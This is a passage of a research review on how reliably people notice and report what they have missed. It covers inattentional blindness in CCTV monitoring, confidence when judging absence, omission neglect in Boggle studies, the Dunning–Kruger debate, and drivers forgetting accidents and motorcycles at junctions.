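Participants in all three experiments were biased towards answering "no". Without this bias, misses would have fallen by a third or more, but false alarms would have risen to between 16% and 25%. The bias is not necessarily a mistake, because someone with only a vague impression may say "no" to avoid a second question about what the object was.

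The much larger bias in experiment 4 surprised Nartker and colleagues, since participants had five seconds to decide. However, almost the same share of people reported a non-existent object in experiments 4 and 5, which suggests that both groups wanted about the same amount of evidence before saying "yes". The object in experiment 4 was harder to notice, which raises c, the measure of bias, even if the amount of evidence people want stays the same.

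### What a denial leaves open

The follow-up results show that "I noticed nothing" is not proof that nothing registered, but they don't establish that each person who said it could have described the object. In the first experiment, 68 of 107 answers were correct, which is what one would expect if everybody had a faint impression of the line, or if 29 people knew which side it was on and half of the other 78 guessed correctly. In experiment 5, the score for shape would be the same if one person in eleven knew the shape and the rest had no idea.

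Nartker and colleagues prefer the first kind of explanation, in which inattention weakens perception without abolishing it. They also warn against sorting individuals into those who saw and those who didn't. Someone who answers correctly may have guessed, and someone who answers wrongly may have noticed a feature the experimenters didn't ask about, or may have blinked at the wrong moment rather than been inattentive. The answers also can't settle whether the information was conscious. Nartker and colleagues think it probably was, but they present this as tentative.

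People who say they saw nothing can differ greatly in how much information they picked up. In *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli*, 43 people looked at hard-to-see pictures of faces and houses. In one condition, they could still tell faces from houses when they called a picture invisible, with a d′ of 1.20 (about 73% correct). In another, they called nearly every picture invisible and their d′ was 0.02, which is close to chance.

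Investigators often press a witness with more yes-or-no questions, such as whether anything seemed odd or whether the colours looked different. Nartker and colleagues point out that each of these questions has the same bias as the original, and that people may be unwilling to take back an earlier "no". Asking the witness to choose between two answers avoids much of this problem. But the investigator must already know what the overseer missed, and an overseer who guesses about a single event has a 50% chance of being right. Repeating the test would reduce the role of luck, but the event would no longer be unexpected after the first trial.

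### Operators watching security footage

Näsholm and colleagues studied a task much closer to an overseer's job. Of their 171 participants, 84 were infantry soldiers who monitored closed-circuit television (CCTV) as part of their duties and had an estimated 48 to 912 hours of experience. The other 87 were university students and staff who had never done such work. Each participant watched footage of an alley and described any possible security threats aloud, as if to a colleague approaching the scene.

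The main action was a quarrel among four people, followed by an apparent drug deal and the theft of a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. All 20 people in a pilot test saw her when they knew to look for her.

In the questionnaire after the footage, 66% of the participants did not both report the woman and describe her correctly. They missed the pirate (79%) more often than the woman with the parcel (55%). This fits the idea that people notice more of what is relevant to their task, though the woman with the parcel also moved more because she had to bend down.

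The miss rate was even higher in the recordings of what participants said while watching, where 80% did not report the woman by the same strict standard. Näsholm and colleagues also tried a lenient standard, which accepted any mention of a figure in the background. The share who missed her then fell to 39% in the questionnaire and 57% in the recordings. The miss rate for the same 171 people therefore ranged from 39% to 80%, depending on when they reported and how much detail the researchers required.

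If participants had seen the woman and then forgotten her, they should have mentioned her while watching and left her out of the questionnaire. More people did the opposite, and Näsholm and colleagues conclude that inattentional blindness is not a failure of memory. Their recordings are good evidence against forgetting as the main cause, but weaker evidence that the silent participants saw nothing. Participants may have seen her and not mentioned her, because they were busy describing a fight and a theft, or because they had been told to report threats and did not consider a pirate in an alley to be one.

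The questionnaire may have helped people recall something they had seen, or encouraged them to invent something. One participant remembered a man with a saxophone, which could have come from a poor glimpse of the woman or from imagination alone. Every version of the footage included her, so the experiment could not show how many people would have described a background figure who wasn't there.

For security work, the spoken reports matter more, because a colleague can act only on what the operator says at the time. Of the participants whose footage included the parcel, 70% never correctly reported the woman while watching. A manager who relied on the questionnaire would have put that figure at 55% and so overestimated how many operators would have raised the alarm.

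Experience made no clear difference. About 68% of the soldiers and 65% of the untrained participants missed the woman by the strict standard in the questionnaire. With groups of this size, the soldiers could still have had a modest advantage, but one much larger than ten percentage points would be hard to reconcile with the results. Watching for 43 minutes rather than two also made no significant difference. However, the longer version mostly showed an almost empty alley, and the quarrel may have made participants alert again.

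Other experiments provide mixed evidence on whether expertise helps. Hults and colleagues describe a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. In another experiment that Näsholm and colleagues discuss, 83% of radiologists searching lung scans missed a picture of a gorilla, as did all of the untrained observers. However, people who had played basketball for more than ten years noticed the gorilla in the basketball video more often than novices did. Näsholm and colleagues suggest that operators may learn what to look for in one setting without getting better at noticing surprises elsewhere, which would explain why soldiers used to military sites had no advantage in a civilian alley.

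A meta-analysis of 38 articles, cited by Hults and colleagues, found little sign that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice the unexpected.

Missing the parcel may not count as inattentional blindness under the strict definition that Hults and colleagues set out, because an operator whose job is to report threats has some reason to look for parcels. The distinction matters for theories of attention, and perhaps for choosing a remedy, but Hults and colleagues acknowledge that it makes no difference to a patient whose doctor has missed a guidewire left inside the body. People also miss things they are looking for when those things are rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated luggage search in which observers missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

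### How sure people are that nothing was there

An auditor might hope to find misses by rechecking hesitant "no" answers. In Nartker and colleagues' third experiment, every participant saw a display containing a red line, so every "no" was a miss. Only 12% of those who said "no" chose the highest confidence level, compared with 73% of those who said "yes", so most people who missed the line were at least a little unsure.

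Confidence in a "no" would be more useful if people were surer when nothing was there than when they had missed something. Researchers usually test this by comparing the confidence of a randomly chosen correct "no" with that of a randomly chosen miss. If the correct answer has the higher confidence only half of the time, confidence does not help find the misses. Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, summarise the general finding that people are slower and less confident when they report that something is absent than when they report that it is present, and that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right.

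Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people have to infer absence. Seeing a glass of water on a desk is direct evidence that it is there. To conclude that there is no glass, a person must not see one and must also believe that they would have seen it if it were there. That belief is about their own eyesight and attention, and the conclusion can be no more reliable than the belief.

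In a memory experiment that Mazor describes, researchers led some participants to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and led others to believe the reverse. In a later memory test, those who believed that common words were easier to remember were more likely to say that a common word had not been on the list, apparently because they reasoned that they would have remembered it.

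Signal detection theory offers a more mathematical explanation. Evidence often varies more when a signal is present than when it is absent, because some signals are obvious and others barely perceptible. Suppose the evidence averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when there is no signal, and averages 2 when there is one. Suppose also that an observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds 1, and feels sure whenever it is below 0 or above 2. The table shows how often she feels sure if the standard deviation with a signal is also 1, and then if it is 1.6.

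| Answer | Sure, if signals vary as much as noise | Sure, if signals vary more |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" | 59% | 68% |
| Mistaken "yes" (false alarm) | 14% | 14% |
| Correct "no" | 59% | 59% |
| Mistaken "no" (miss) | 14% | 40% |

When signals vary more in strength, an observer's confidence is still a good indicator that a "yes" is right but a much poorer indicator that a "no" is right, because the weakest signals produce so little evidence that the observer confidently dismisses them.

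People also tend to base confidence on the evidence for their answer and neglect the evidence against it. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces*, show that this can be rational when a person has many possibilities in mind. In their model, if ten possibilities are open and there is equal evidence for each of the other nine, confidence in the chosen answer is nine times as sensitive to evidence for that answer as to evidence for any one alternative. The model concerns choices between things that might be present. But if people judge absence in the same way, they have little to base their confidence on, since there is rarely positive evidence that nothing is there.

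The cause of a miss also affects whether people's confidence helps to identify it. *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance* (Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2010 experiment in which Kanai, Walsh and Tseng used six methods to make people miss a target. Three methods weakened or suppressed the image, for example by reducing its contrast, and people were about as confident in their misses as in their correct "no" answers. The other three overloaded or misdirected attention, for example by adding a second task, and people's confidence differed between misses and correct "no" answers.

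Meuwese and colleagues (2014) compared detecting an animal in a degraded picture with categorising it. People's confidence was a better guide to their accuracy when they were categorising, mainly because it was a weaker guide in the detection task when they said there was no animal.

In their own experiment, Kellij and colleagues compared degraded pictures with the attentional blink, a lapse of attention. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of pictures, people often miss the second if it comes between about 0.2 and 0.45 seconds after the first. The experimenters adjusted the degraded pictures so that 35 students were correct about 70% of the time in both conditions. Confidence was about equally informative in the two conditions after a "yes", but after a "no" it was more informative when the blink caused the misses. The evidence for this difference is thin (p = .046), but the difference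 agrees with the 2010 result.

Mazor suggests that people can notice their own lapses of attention more easily than a loss of information from the senses. A guard who has just looked at his phone knows he may have missed something on the screen, but he may not notice that dirt is slowly dimming the camera. Kellij and colleagues prefer an explanation based on how much the signals vary. They estimated that the evidence from degraded animal pictures varied about 15% more than that from pictures without animals, while in the blink condition it varied about 10% less. They admit that a difference in how people form their confidence could produce the same pattern.

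Either explanation offers some hope for overseers, since they probably miss many things because they are attending to something else. But the students in the blink experiment judged hundreds of trials and knew that a second target might appear in each one. A CCTV operator absorbed in a bicycle theft has no such warning about a woman in the background, and may not realise there was anything else to attend to.

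When people doubt their own report of seeing nothing, that doubt can also be a sign that they took in some information. In *Spatiotemporal Dissociation of Brain Activity underlying Subjective Awareness, Objective Performance and Confidence (2014)*, 11 people looked for a faint striped pattern shown so briefly that they reported seeing it about half of the time. When they said they had not seen it, they still gave the correct direction of the stripes in 62% of trials, compared with 97% when they said they had. The surer they were that they had seen nothing, the less accurate they were about the direction.

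Almost every trial in that experiment contained a pattern, so the result compares misses with each other and does not show that people were less sure of a miss than of a correct "no". The result is still a reason to check again when an overseer hesitates before saying that all is well. Confident denials are harder to interpret. The people who looked for stripes knew less about them when they were surer that they had seen none, but in Nartker and colleagues' third experiment, the people most certain that they had noticed nothing unusual chose the correct side of the screen about 60% of the time.

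## People estimating how much they have missed

A CCTV operator who spent five minutes following a fight may be unable to name anything she missed elsewhere on the screen. Her estimate of how much she missed would still be useful to an auditor if such estimates increased with the actual number of misses.

Caputo and Dunning (2005) tested how well people can estimate how much they have missed. Their first study used Boggle, a game in which players look for English words in a four-by-four grid of letters. Participants spent three minutes on each of three puzzles and then rated their performance and their ability. Some participants got puzzles with many more solutions than others did. Dunning reports in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011) that participants thought they had missed 18 words on average, when they had missed 154. For a player who found 30 words, those averages would mean an estimated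 miss rate of 38% (18 of 48) and a true rate of 84% (154 of 184).

The players' estimates were not significantly correlated with the number of words they had missed (r = −.15), so a player who guessed 30 had not necessarily missed more than one who guessed 10. An auditor therefore could not correct the estimates by multiplying each one by eight or nine, as would be possible if the underestimate were consistent.

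Caputo and Dunning also calculated the weight of two numbers, words found and words missed, in participants' ratings of themselves. They then showed participants the full list of solutions and asked them to rate themselves again. A weight of zero means the number had no bearing on the rating, and a negative weight for words missed means people who missed more words rated themselves lower.

| | Ability, before seeing the list | Ability, after | Performance, before | Performance, after |
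|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words found | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Words missed | 0.00 | −0.29 | 0.06 | −0.23 |

At first, participants rated themselves on the words they had found and ignored the ones they had missed. Once they learned about the missed words, they counted those words against themselves. This suggests that they hadn't known what they had missed, since people who were merely unwilling to admit their misses would have had little reason to change their ratings.

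Caputo and Dunning reported that participants informed of their omissions gave them as much weight as the solutions they had found. But in the Boggle data, missed words counted about half as much as found words in the ability ratings and about two-thirds as much in the performance ratings, and the performance weight falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Some participants may also have lowered their ratings because the experimenter had just shown them a long list of failures and seemed to expect lower ratings.

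A Boggle player may also miss words that she doesn't know. Dunning prints a sample puzzle with 15 solutions, including "knop", "jink" and "nim". Somebody who had never met these words could look at the letters and not realise they had missed anything. Overseers are in the same position with faults that they wouldn't recognise as faults.

People need to know what counts as a mistake to notice it, even when they can watch a recording of their own work. In a study that Dunning also describes, first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. The students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six. The students recognised 92% of the errors with gloves, but only 24% of those with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs.

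### Hidden names, flawed studies and bets

Other tasks in the 2005 paper were closer to an overseer's work. *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) describes one in which students searched for an artist's name hidden in his paintings and another in which they looked for grammatical errors in a passage. Across the tasks, students judged their performance far more accurately after learning what they had missed.

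The fourth study tested psychology graduate students, who had relevant training. Caputo and Dunning emailed a national sample of them and asked them to criticise the methods of four studies, into which the researchers had built varying numbers of flaws. According to Dunning, the number of flaws that students missed was unrelated to how well they thought they had done. After learning what they had missed, the students lowered their ratings of their own methodological skills, except for the skills they used in their own research. An overseer might likewise accept that she missed planted faults in a test and still believe that she would catch nearly everything on the system she works with every day.

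In the fifth study, participants could bet on beating another student at Boggle, and they staked less money after learning which words they had missed. The bets are some evidence that people believed the lower ratings they gave. However, a long list of missed words is a poor reason to expect to lose, because the opponent would probably miss most of them too. Participants may have first ignored their misses and then given them too much weight.

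In all of these studies, people learned about their misses on a task they had already finished. Whether they would then estimate their misses better on the next task is a separate question. Researchers have since given feedback between rounds to programmers supervising AI agents.

### Expecting to notice

People can also misjudge, before a task starts, how much they will miss. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change in something in view, such as a coffee cup that disappears between two shots of a film. Levin, Momen, Drivdahl and Simons (2000) described changes from earlier experiments and asked people whether they would notice them. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that 83% expected to notice changes that only 11% of the participants in the original experiments had noticed. This error is called "change blindness blindness". It persisted even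 when people imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views. In a later study, fewer than 15% of people mentioned memory when they explained their predictions, and some thought the changes would "just pop out".

The two percentages come from different people, and those making predictions already knew what would change. The experimenters had chosen changes that people rarely notice, so the gap for an ordinary change is probably smaller. The predictions were about an imagined task, whereas the Boggle players judged one they had just done.

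Even so, the predictions matter for what people conclude when they see nothing, because on Mazor's account that conclusion depends on whether they believe they would have noticed. Beck and colleagues imagine a patient in a doctor's waiting room who looks down at a magazine just as a man takes a purse from a chair. A nurse then asks her whether the man took anything. Suppose there was a 20% chance that he would, and that the patient never imagines thefts that didn't happen. If the patient would notice a theft 83% of the time, seeing nothing should lower that chance to about 4%. If she would notice only 11% of the time, it should fall only to about 18%. A patient who believes she would notice 83% of the time will tell the nurse with some confidence that the man took nothing.

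People also misjudge what affects their chances of noticing. Beck and colleagues showed students a photograph for two seconds, a blank screen for a fifth of a second, then the same scene with one object replaced. Some students knew that an object would change. Others were searching for a pair of eyeglasses, and the experimenters asked them about the change only afterwards. Students who weren't expecting a change missed more, especially when the scene contained many objects. But students who only predicted how they would do expected to do equally well in both situations, however many objects there were. Predictions were less inaccurate in a second experiment that stressed the difference between the two tasks. An overseer who has practised looking for known faults may similarly overestimate how well she would spot one that nobody had mentioned.

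### A statistical objection

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning published a finding that the poorest performers overestimate themselves the most. They argued that people who lack a skill need that same skill to recognise when they have done a task badly. If they are right, the overseers who miss the most will also be the least able to tell how much they have missed.

Critics reply that ordinary statistics could produce much of this pattern. One critic describes in Fortune (2023) how he and his colleagues gave 1,154 fictional people random test scores and random beliefs about their rank, then split them into quarters by score. The bottom quarter of such a group has an average true rank near the 12th percentile and an average believed rank near the 50th, so it appears to overestimate itself by almost 40 points. The top quarter appears to underestimate itself by a similar amount. This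 is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people chosen for an extreme value on one will be closer to average on the other.

Real people also tend to rate themselves above average, which makes the poorest performers look worse and the best look more accurate. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, asked 124 students how they had done on a course exam. On average, the students put themselves in the 68th percentile, though their true average was the 49th. A single rule comes close to reproducing the results for both ends of the class:

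believed percentile = 68 + 0.17 × (actual percentile − 49)

The rule gives an average estimate of 62 for students in the bottom quarter, whose true average was the 15th percentile, and their actual estimate was 61. It gives 74 for the top quarter, whose true average was the 87th percentile, and they estimated 73. Because the rule treats every student alike, the pattern can arise even if weak students have no less insight than strong ones.

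*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) argues that the limits of the scale can add to the effect. Somebody who scores 5 out of 100 can underestimate that score by at most 5 points but can overestimate it by up to 95.

### The reply from Ehrlinger and colleagues

Luck is one reason beliefs and scores are only loosely related. A student who knows the course well but scores in the bottom quarter on a bad day looks overconfident, even if she rated her usual ability correctly. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller argued in 2002 that much of the overestimation disappears after a correction for this kind of error.

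Ehrlinger and colleagues made the correction using a second exam given five weeks later. Students' raw scores on the two exams correlated at .50, so luck and other passing influences affected them. Dividing the slope of the line relating believed scores to actual scores by .50 estimates the slope for a perfectly reliable exam. The correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 8.4 to 7.2 points out of 40, but it reduced the top quarter's underestimate from 1.7 points to 0.2.

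The same researchers found a similar pattern at a debating tournament, where teams did not learn their results until after six rounds. The bottom quarter of teams thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won only 22%. Correcting for unreliability in the scores that teams expected from the judges again made little difference.

Another objection is that people struggle to know how others have done. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) argued this after finding that people of all abilities rated themselves low compared with others on tasks that seemed hard, which made the best performers look the most mistaken. But the exam overestimate of 8.4 points was for the students' own raw scores, which they could judge without knowing anything about their classmates. An overseer estimating her misses makes the same kind of judgment.

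Some poor performers may know how badly they did and prefer not to admit it, but this is unlikely to explain all of their large errors. Ehrlinger and colleagues offered students $100 for estimating their score on a logic test exactly. Nobody won it, and large errors remained. People were no more accurate with this offer, with a smaller one at a shooting competition, or when they expected to explain their answers to a professor. The three experiments had only 42 to 57 participants each, so they could have missed a modest improvement. *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students* cites another study in which poor performers overestimated their results significantly less when they were paid for accuracy.

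The correction for luck doesn't answer a harder part of the objection, which is that good and poor students may be equally bad at judging their scores. The whole class overestimated its raw score by about 3.5 points, nearly half of the bottom quarter's corrected error. Equally bad judgment could produce the rest, because if everyone guesses about 30, the students who scored 22 will overestimate more than those who scored higher.

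*Skill and self-knowledge* tested the double burden more directly. It measured skill in a separate block of trials so that one lucky or unlucky score would not affect both the measure of skill and the measure of overestimation. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, but nearly all of that gap came from their lower scores. Differences in how well people could judge their own performance added almost nothing to the gap or slightly narrowed it.

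Dunning answers that "regression" names the weak relation between belief and performance but doesn't explain it. That is a fair reply to anyone who takes the objection to show that people judge themselves well. It does less to defend the double burden, because the relation would also be weak if people at every skill level had equally poor insight.

### What the objection leaves standing

The Boggle players, good and bad performers together, thought they had missed 18 words on average but had missed 154. Regression to the mean pulls the extremes of a group towards its average, but it cannot create a gap that large between the average estimate and the average number missed. It also cannot explain the gap between the 83% and 11% for noticing changes.

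An unreliable test also cannot easily explain why missed words did not affect the players' ratings. The experimenters knew exactly how many words each puzzle contained and varied that number themselves. The number of words found clearly influenced the ratings, so they were not too noisy to reflect anything. The before-and-after comparison included all participants, whatever their scores, so regression to the mean gives no reason to expect that missed words would start affecting the ratings once people had seen the list.

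A general tendency to think well of oneself is harder to rule out. It could have lowered the players' estimates of their misses, and the money experiments tested guesses about exam-style scores, not omissions. But if it had lowered everyone's estimates equally, players who had missed more would still have given higher estimates than the others, and they did not.

Random error in the estimates could have hidden a weak relation, so the correlation of −.15 doesn't prove that people have no sense of how much they miss. The objection also gives an auditor good reason not to assume that the overseers who miss the most are the worst at estimating their misses. A highly skilled overseer's low estimate needs checking too, since her estimate may be more accurate only because she has fewer misses to underestimate.

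## Drivers asked about near-accidents

A driver who brakes hard to avoid a van has noticed the danger, unlike the Boggle players, who couldn't count words they had never found. If she doesn't mention it two weeks later, she has forgotten it, no longer thinks it worth mentioning or prefers to keep quiet. Researchers can therefore use near-accidents to measure how much of what people notice is missing from their later accounts.

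Chapman and Underwood (2000), in *Forgetting near-accidents*, began with a pilot study in which drivers carried small tape recorders in their cars and reported any near-accidents after each journey. The recordings confirmed that people greatly underestimate how many near-accidents they have when they are simply asked to recall them. The main study compared what 70 or 80 drivers (versions of the abstract disagree) reported and later recalled about more than 7,000 journeys over a year. The drivers mentioned more than 400 near-accidents, about one for every 17 journeys. After a delay of up to two weeks, they no longer reported an estimated 80% of incidents.

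The estimate comes from comparing what drivers reported promptly with what they recalled later. If drivers report 10 near-accidents per 100 journeys straight away but recall only 2 per 100 later, the loss is 80%. Because the estimate covers any delay up to a fortnight, it doesn't show whether most of the loss happened overnight or over several days.

Both the prompt report and the later one come from the drivers, so a cyclist whom a driver nearly hit without noticing would appear in neither. Suppose a group of drivers has 200 near-accidents, notices 100 and later recalls 20. They have recalled 20% of the near-accidents they noticed but only 10% of those that happened. Comparing the two reports can give only the first percentage, and finding the second would require something like a dashboard camera.

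Drivers may also have remembered some of the incidents they no longer reported. A driver who reports after every journey may include a mild scare that she wouldn't call a near-accident two weeks later, and regular reporting may make her more alert to close calls. To report a miss, a driver has to recognise it, remember it and disclose it. The comparison includes only misses that drivers had already recognised, and it gives a combined figure of about 20% for remembering and disclosing them.

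### Severity and blame

Drivers were least likely to forget near-accidents that were serious or for which they admitted blame. Chapman writes on his University of Nottingham research page, *Current Research*, that drivers seem particularly likely to forget minor incidents for which they did not feel responsible.

The result for blame is some evidence that concealment isn't the main reason for the missing reports, because a driver who wanted to look good would leave out her own mistakes first. It isn't conclusive, since the drivers most inclined to hide their mistakes may never have admitted blame. Chapman and Underwood also examined driving experience, but in their conclusions they name only severity and blame as making an incident harder to forget.

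If people remember serious incidents better than minor ones, their accounts will make the typical incident look more serious than it was. For example, if a group of drivers had 100 near-accidents, 10 of them serious, and later recalled half of the serious ones and a sixth of the rest, they would describe 20 incidents, 5 of them serious. The serious share would rise from 10% to 25%. An overseer's account of a month's work could be distorted in the same way. It might also include too many of her own mistakes and too few of the small faults she caught in the system, which are often what auditors most want to know about.

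### Accidents over three years

A collision usually leaves damage, and often paperwork, so drivers ought to remember it better than a near-accident. In 1987 and 1988, Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory sent questionnaires to 30,000 drivers. Those aged 23 or over had to list and date every accident they had been involved in as a driver in the previous three years, including those that damaged only property. Maycock, Lockwood and Lester (1991) analysed more than 18,500 replies in *The accident liability of car drivers*.

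The researchers had no official record of each driver's accidents, so they used the dates drivers gave to estimate how many had been forgotten. Accidents should be spread about evenly over three years, or be slightly more common in the earlier years, when the drivers were younger and less experienced. But of the accidents the drivers dated, 23% were in the first year, 33% in the second and 44% in the most recent. On average, each year's figure is about 72% of the next year's, which suggests that drivers forget about 28% of their accidents each year. In a fuller model that allowed for age, experience, mileage and other factors, the estimated loss was 30% a year for all accidents and 18% for those involving an injury.

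If drivers forget at a constant rate, the share of accidents they will report from the last T years is:

P = (1 − e^(−uT)) / uT

Here u is the annual rate of forgetting, which Maycock and colleagues estimate at 0.36 for all accidents and 0.20 for injury accidents. Over three years, drivers would report about 61% of all their accidents and 75% of their injury accidents. Drivers in the survey reported an average of 0.12 accidents a year, so the true figure would be roughly 0.20. At these rates, drivers would forget 80% of all their accidents in about four and a half years and 80% of their injury accidents in about eight years, compared with two weeks or less for near-accidents.

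The weak point in this calculation is that drivers gave no date for about a fifth of their accidents. Out of every 100 accidents, about 18 were dated to the first year, 26 to the second and 35 to the third, which leaves 20 or so undated. If 15 of those 20 happened in the first year and 5 in the second, the yearly totals would be about 33, 31 and 35, with little sign of forgetting. Maycock and colleagues offer a reasonable but indirect argument against this possibility. Older drivers left out more dates than younger ones, so if the undated accidents were mostly early ones, older drivers' dated accidents should have declined more steeply going back in time, but they did not.

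The rate of forgetting also varied between groups. In the higher socio-economic groups, drivers who never drove in the dark forgot 20% of their accidents a year, while those who did half their driving in the dark forgot 42%. Maycock and colleagues do not explain this difference, and they found no evidence that age, sex or driving experience affected the rate. An average rate may therefore not fit a particular group, as with the correction factors for infections.

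### Comparing drivers' answers with records

A few researchers have checked drivers' memories against official records. Freeman, af Wåhlberg and colleagues (2013), in *The Consistency of Crash Involvement Recall Across Time*, describe a 1972 study in which Cash and Moss compared people's reports of injuries in car crashes with police records. Consistency fell from 87% at three months to 73% after a year. This loss is similar in size to, though somewhat larger than, the 18% that Maycock and colleagues inferred from dates for injury accidents.

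Maycock and colleagues describe another check from the early 1970s, which compared drivers' answers with their insurers' records of claims. Drivers failed to report about 15% of their accidents in a postal questionnaire and about 33% in face-to-face interviews. The laboratory attributed the difference to the postal form, which was more anonymous and gave people time to think back and look things up. If so, drivers have not permanently forgotten a large share of the accidents they leave out in interviews. Both results probably overstate how fully drivers report accidents in general, because accidents that lead to a claim tend to be serious, and filling in the claim form helps people remember them.

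People can also remember an event but put it in the wrong period. A driver asked about the last three years may include an accident from three and a half years ago, or leave out one that she wrongly thinks happened before the period began. Maycock and colleagues expected such errors to have little effect on their results, because studies of memory had found that people date events too early about as often as too late. But even if the errors cancel out in the total, the list of events will be wrong. For example, an overseer might recognise ten of her misses in May. Asked about them in July, she forgets four and adds three from April. She reports nine, which is close to the right number, but only six happened in May, so an auditor who compared only the totals would overestimate how accurately she remembered.

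Freeman and colleagues found this combination of steady totals and unreliable individual answers when they surveyed 214 Australian drivers twice, two months apart. The drivers reported 436 lifetime crashes the first time and 440 the second, a rise that a few new crashes could explain. However, of the 157 who had been in a crash and described their latest one both times, 35 gave a lower lifetime total in the second survey, which is impossible if both answers were right. Another 29 gave a higher total but described the same latest crash, and 10 gave the same total but described a different one. Altogether, 47% of the 157 had made a definite mistake in at least one survey. Another driver reported no crashes in the first survey but described one from 1975 in the second.

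Drivers who gave inconsistent answers had been in an average of 3.2 crashes, compared with 2.3 for the others, so they had more crashes to keep track of. Comparing the two surveys reveals mistakes but cannot show which answer was right. Freeman and colleagues cite a study of bus drivers in which up to 44% of answers did not match official records, and the drivers had reported too many accidents as well as too few.

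A follow-up to the British survey with the same main title, TRL's *The accident liability of car drivers*, found a similar pattern. Individual drivers' estimates of their annual mileage varied a great deal between surveys, but average accident rates were consistent as long as the questions covered the same length of time. That makes surveys useful for comparing groups or years, but the averages can still be too low, because drivers may forget the same share of their accidents each time.

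### Seconds after looking

Forgetting may also explain some cases in which people say they never noticed something. Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often report that they looked carefully and did not see it. Researchers usually class these crashes as "look but fail to see" errors. According to *Understanding the 'Look but Fail to See' Error* (Robbins, 2019), this explanation assumes that the driver looked towards the motorcycle but never formed a mental representation of it. But a driver who saw the motorcycle and forgot it two seconds later could say just as honestly that she hadn't seen it.

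In *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) tested drivers in a simulator built around a complete BMW Mini. Drivers approached a crossroads with one vehicle coming from the left and another from the right, both at 30 miles an hour. On some approaches the screens went white without warning, and the driver had to say which vehicles had been there and point to where.

In the first experiment, the screens went white as the driver reached the junction, so she might have been planning to wait. In the other two, the experimenters estimated how far away approaching vehicles had to be for each driver to pull out half the time. They then presented vehicles at that distance and stopped the simulation as the driver began to cross in front of them. The totals in the table follow from the number of vehicles in each test.

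| Experiment | Drivers tested | Motorcycles not reported | Cars not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 of 90 (16%) | 4 of 360 (1.1%) |
| 2 | 30 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 1 of 180 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 45 | 16 of 90 (18%) | 3 of 270 (1.1%) |

Drivers in the third experiment wore eye-tracking glasses. They had looked directly at 11 of the 16 motorcycles they failed to report. The University of Nottingham's press release *Saw but forgot* (2019) states that drivers looked at approaching vehicles and failed to recall them seconds later on up to 15% of occasions. In the third experiment, the only one with eye tracking precise enough to show whether drivers had looked directly at a vehicle, this happened with 11 of 90 motorcycles, or 12%.

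Robbins and colleagues compared each of these 11 cases with a test in which the same driver did report a motorcycle. Drivers did not look at the unreported motorcycles significantly less often or for significantly less time. But between their last look at the motorcycle and pulling out, they made an average of 1.55 large head movements when they failed to report it and 0.64 when they reported it. This interval was 2.2 seconds for unreported motorcycles and 1.0 second for reported ones. What a driver does after looking away cannot change how well she saw the motorcycle, so Robbins and colleagues suggest that new views of the road displaced it from short-term memory.

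That conclusion rests on 11 cases, and other explanations are possible. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that people can look straight at something without taking it in. A driver who had failed to register the motorcycle might also have kept turning her head because she was expecting a second vehicle, in which case the failure led to the extra head movements rather than the reverse. Robbins and colleagues think this unlikely, because drivers typically looked at the motorcycle, then at the car on the other side, then at the road ahead. The unreported motorcycles may also have been farther away, and so harder to make out, when drivers last looked at them. At 30 miles an hour, a motorcycle covers about 15 metres in the extra 1.2 seconds. The experimenters found no link between failures and the distances at which they presented the vehicles, but that doesn't show how far away each motorcycle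 was at the last look.

A later study provides better evidence that drivers forget what they have seen. In *Short term memory and peripheral vision at junctions*, Chapman, Orhan and Moore (2023) showed 68 young drivers still pictures of the road to the right, to the left and straight ahead, on three large screens placed so that the drivers had to turn their heads. The drivers had to respond when they thought it was safe to cross. They were much more likely to cross in front of an oncoming vehicle once they had looked away from it. If they had failed to see the vehicles, they should have made this mistake about as often while facing them.

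Chapman and colleagues' second experiment separated the effect of the number of vehicles from the effect of the time since drivers had seen them. Drivers remembered less when there were more vehicles, but the delay made no clear difference. They conclude that vehicles compete for limited space in visual memory. The result also suggests that the extra head movements in the simulator mattered more than the extra second. The drivers found the task very hard, so the results are better evidence about why people forget vehicles than about how often they forget them on real roads.

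Brighter lights on a motorcycle won't help a driver who has seen it and then forgotten it. Robbins and colleagues proposed teaching drivers to "See bike, say bike", on the theory that new images don't interfere with memory for a spoken word. Chapman and colleagues tested a first version of such training in 2023, and it did not improve drivers' memory for oncoming motorcycles.

These results do not mean that most people who say they saw nothing have forgotten something. Forgetting was not the main reason Näsholm and colleagues' participants failed to report the woman in the CCTV footage. The junction task makes forgetting more likely because drivers have to look away from one vehicle to check for another, much as an overseer has to when switching between several screens. If an overseer says she never saw a warning, a log can show that it appeared and an eye tracker can show that she looked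 at it, but neither can show whether she took it in.

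## Epilepsy patients counting their seizures

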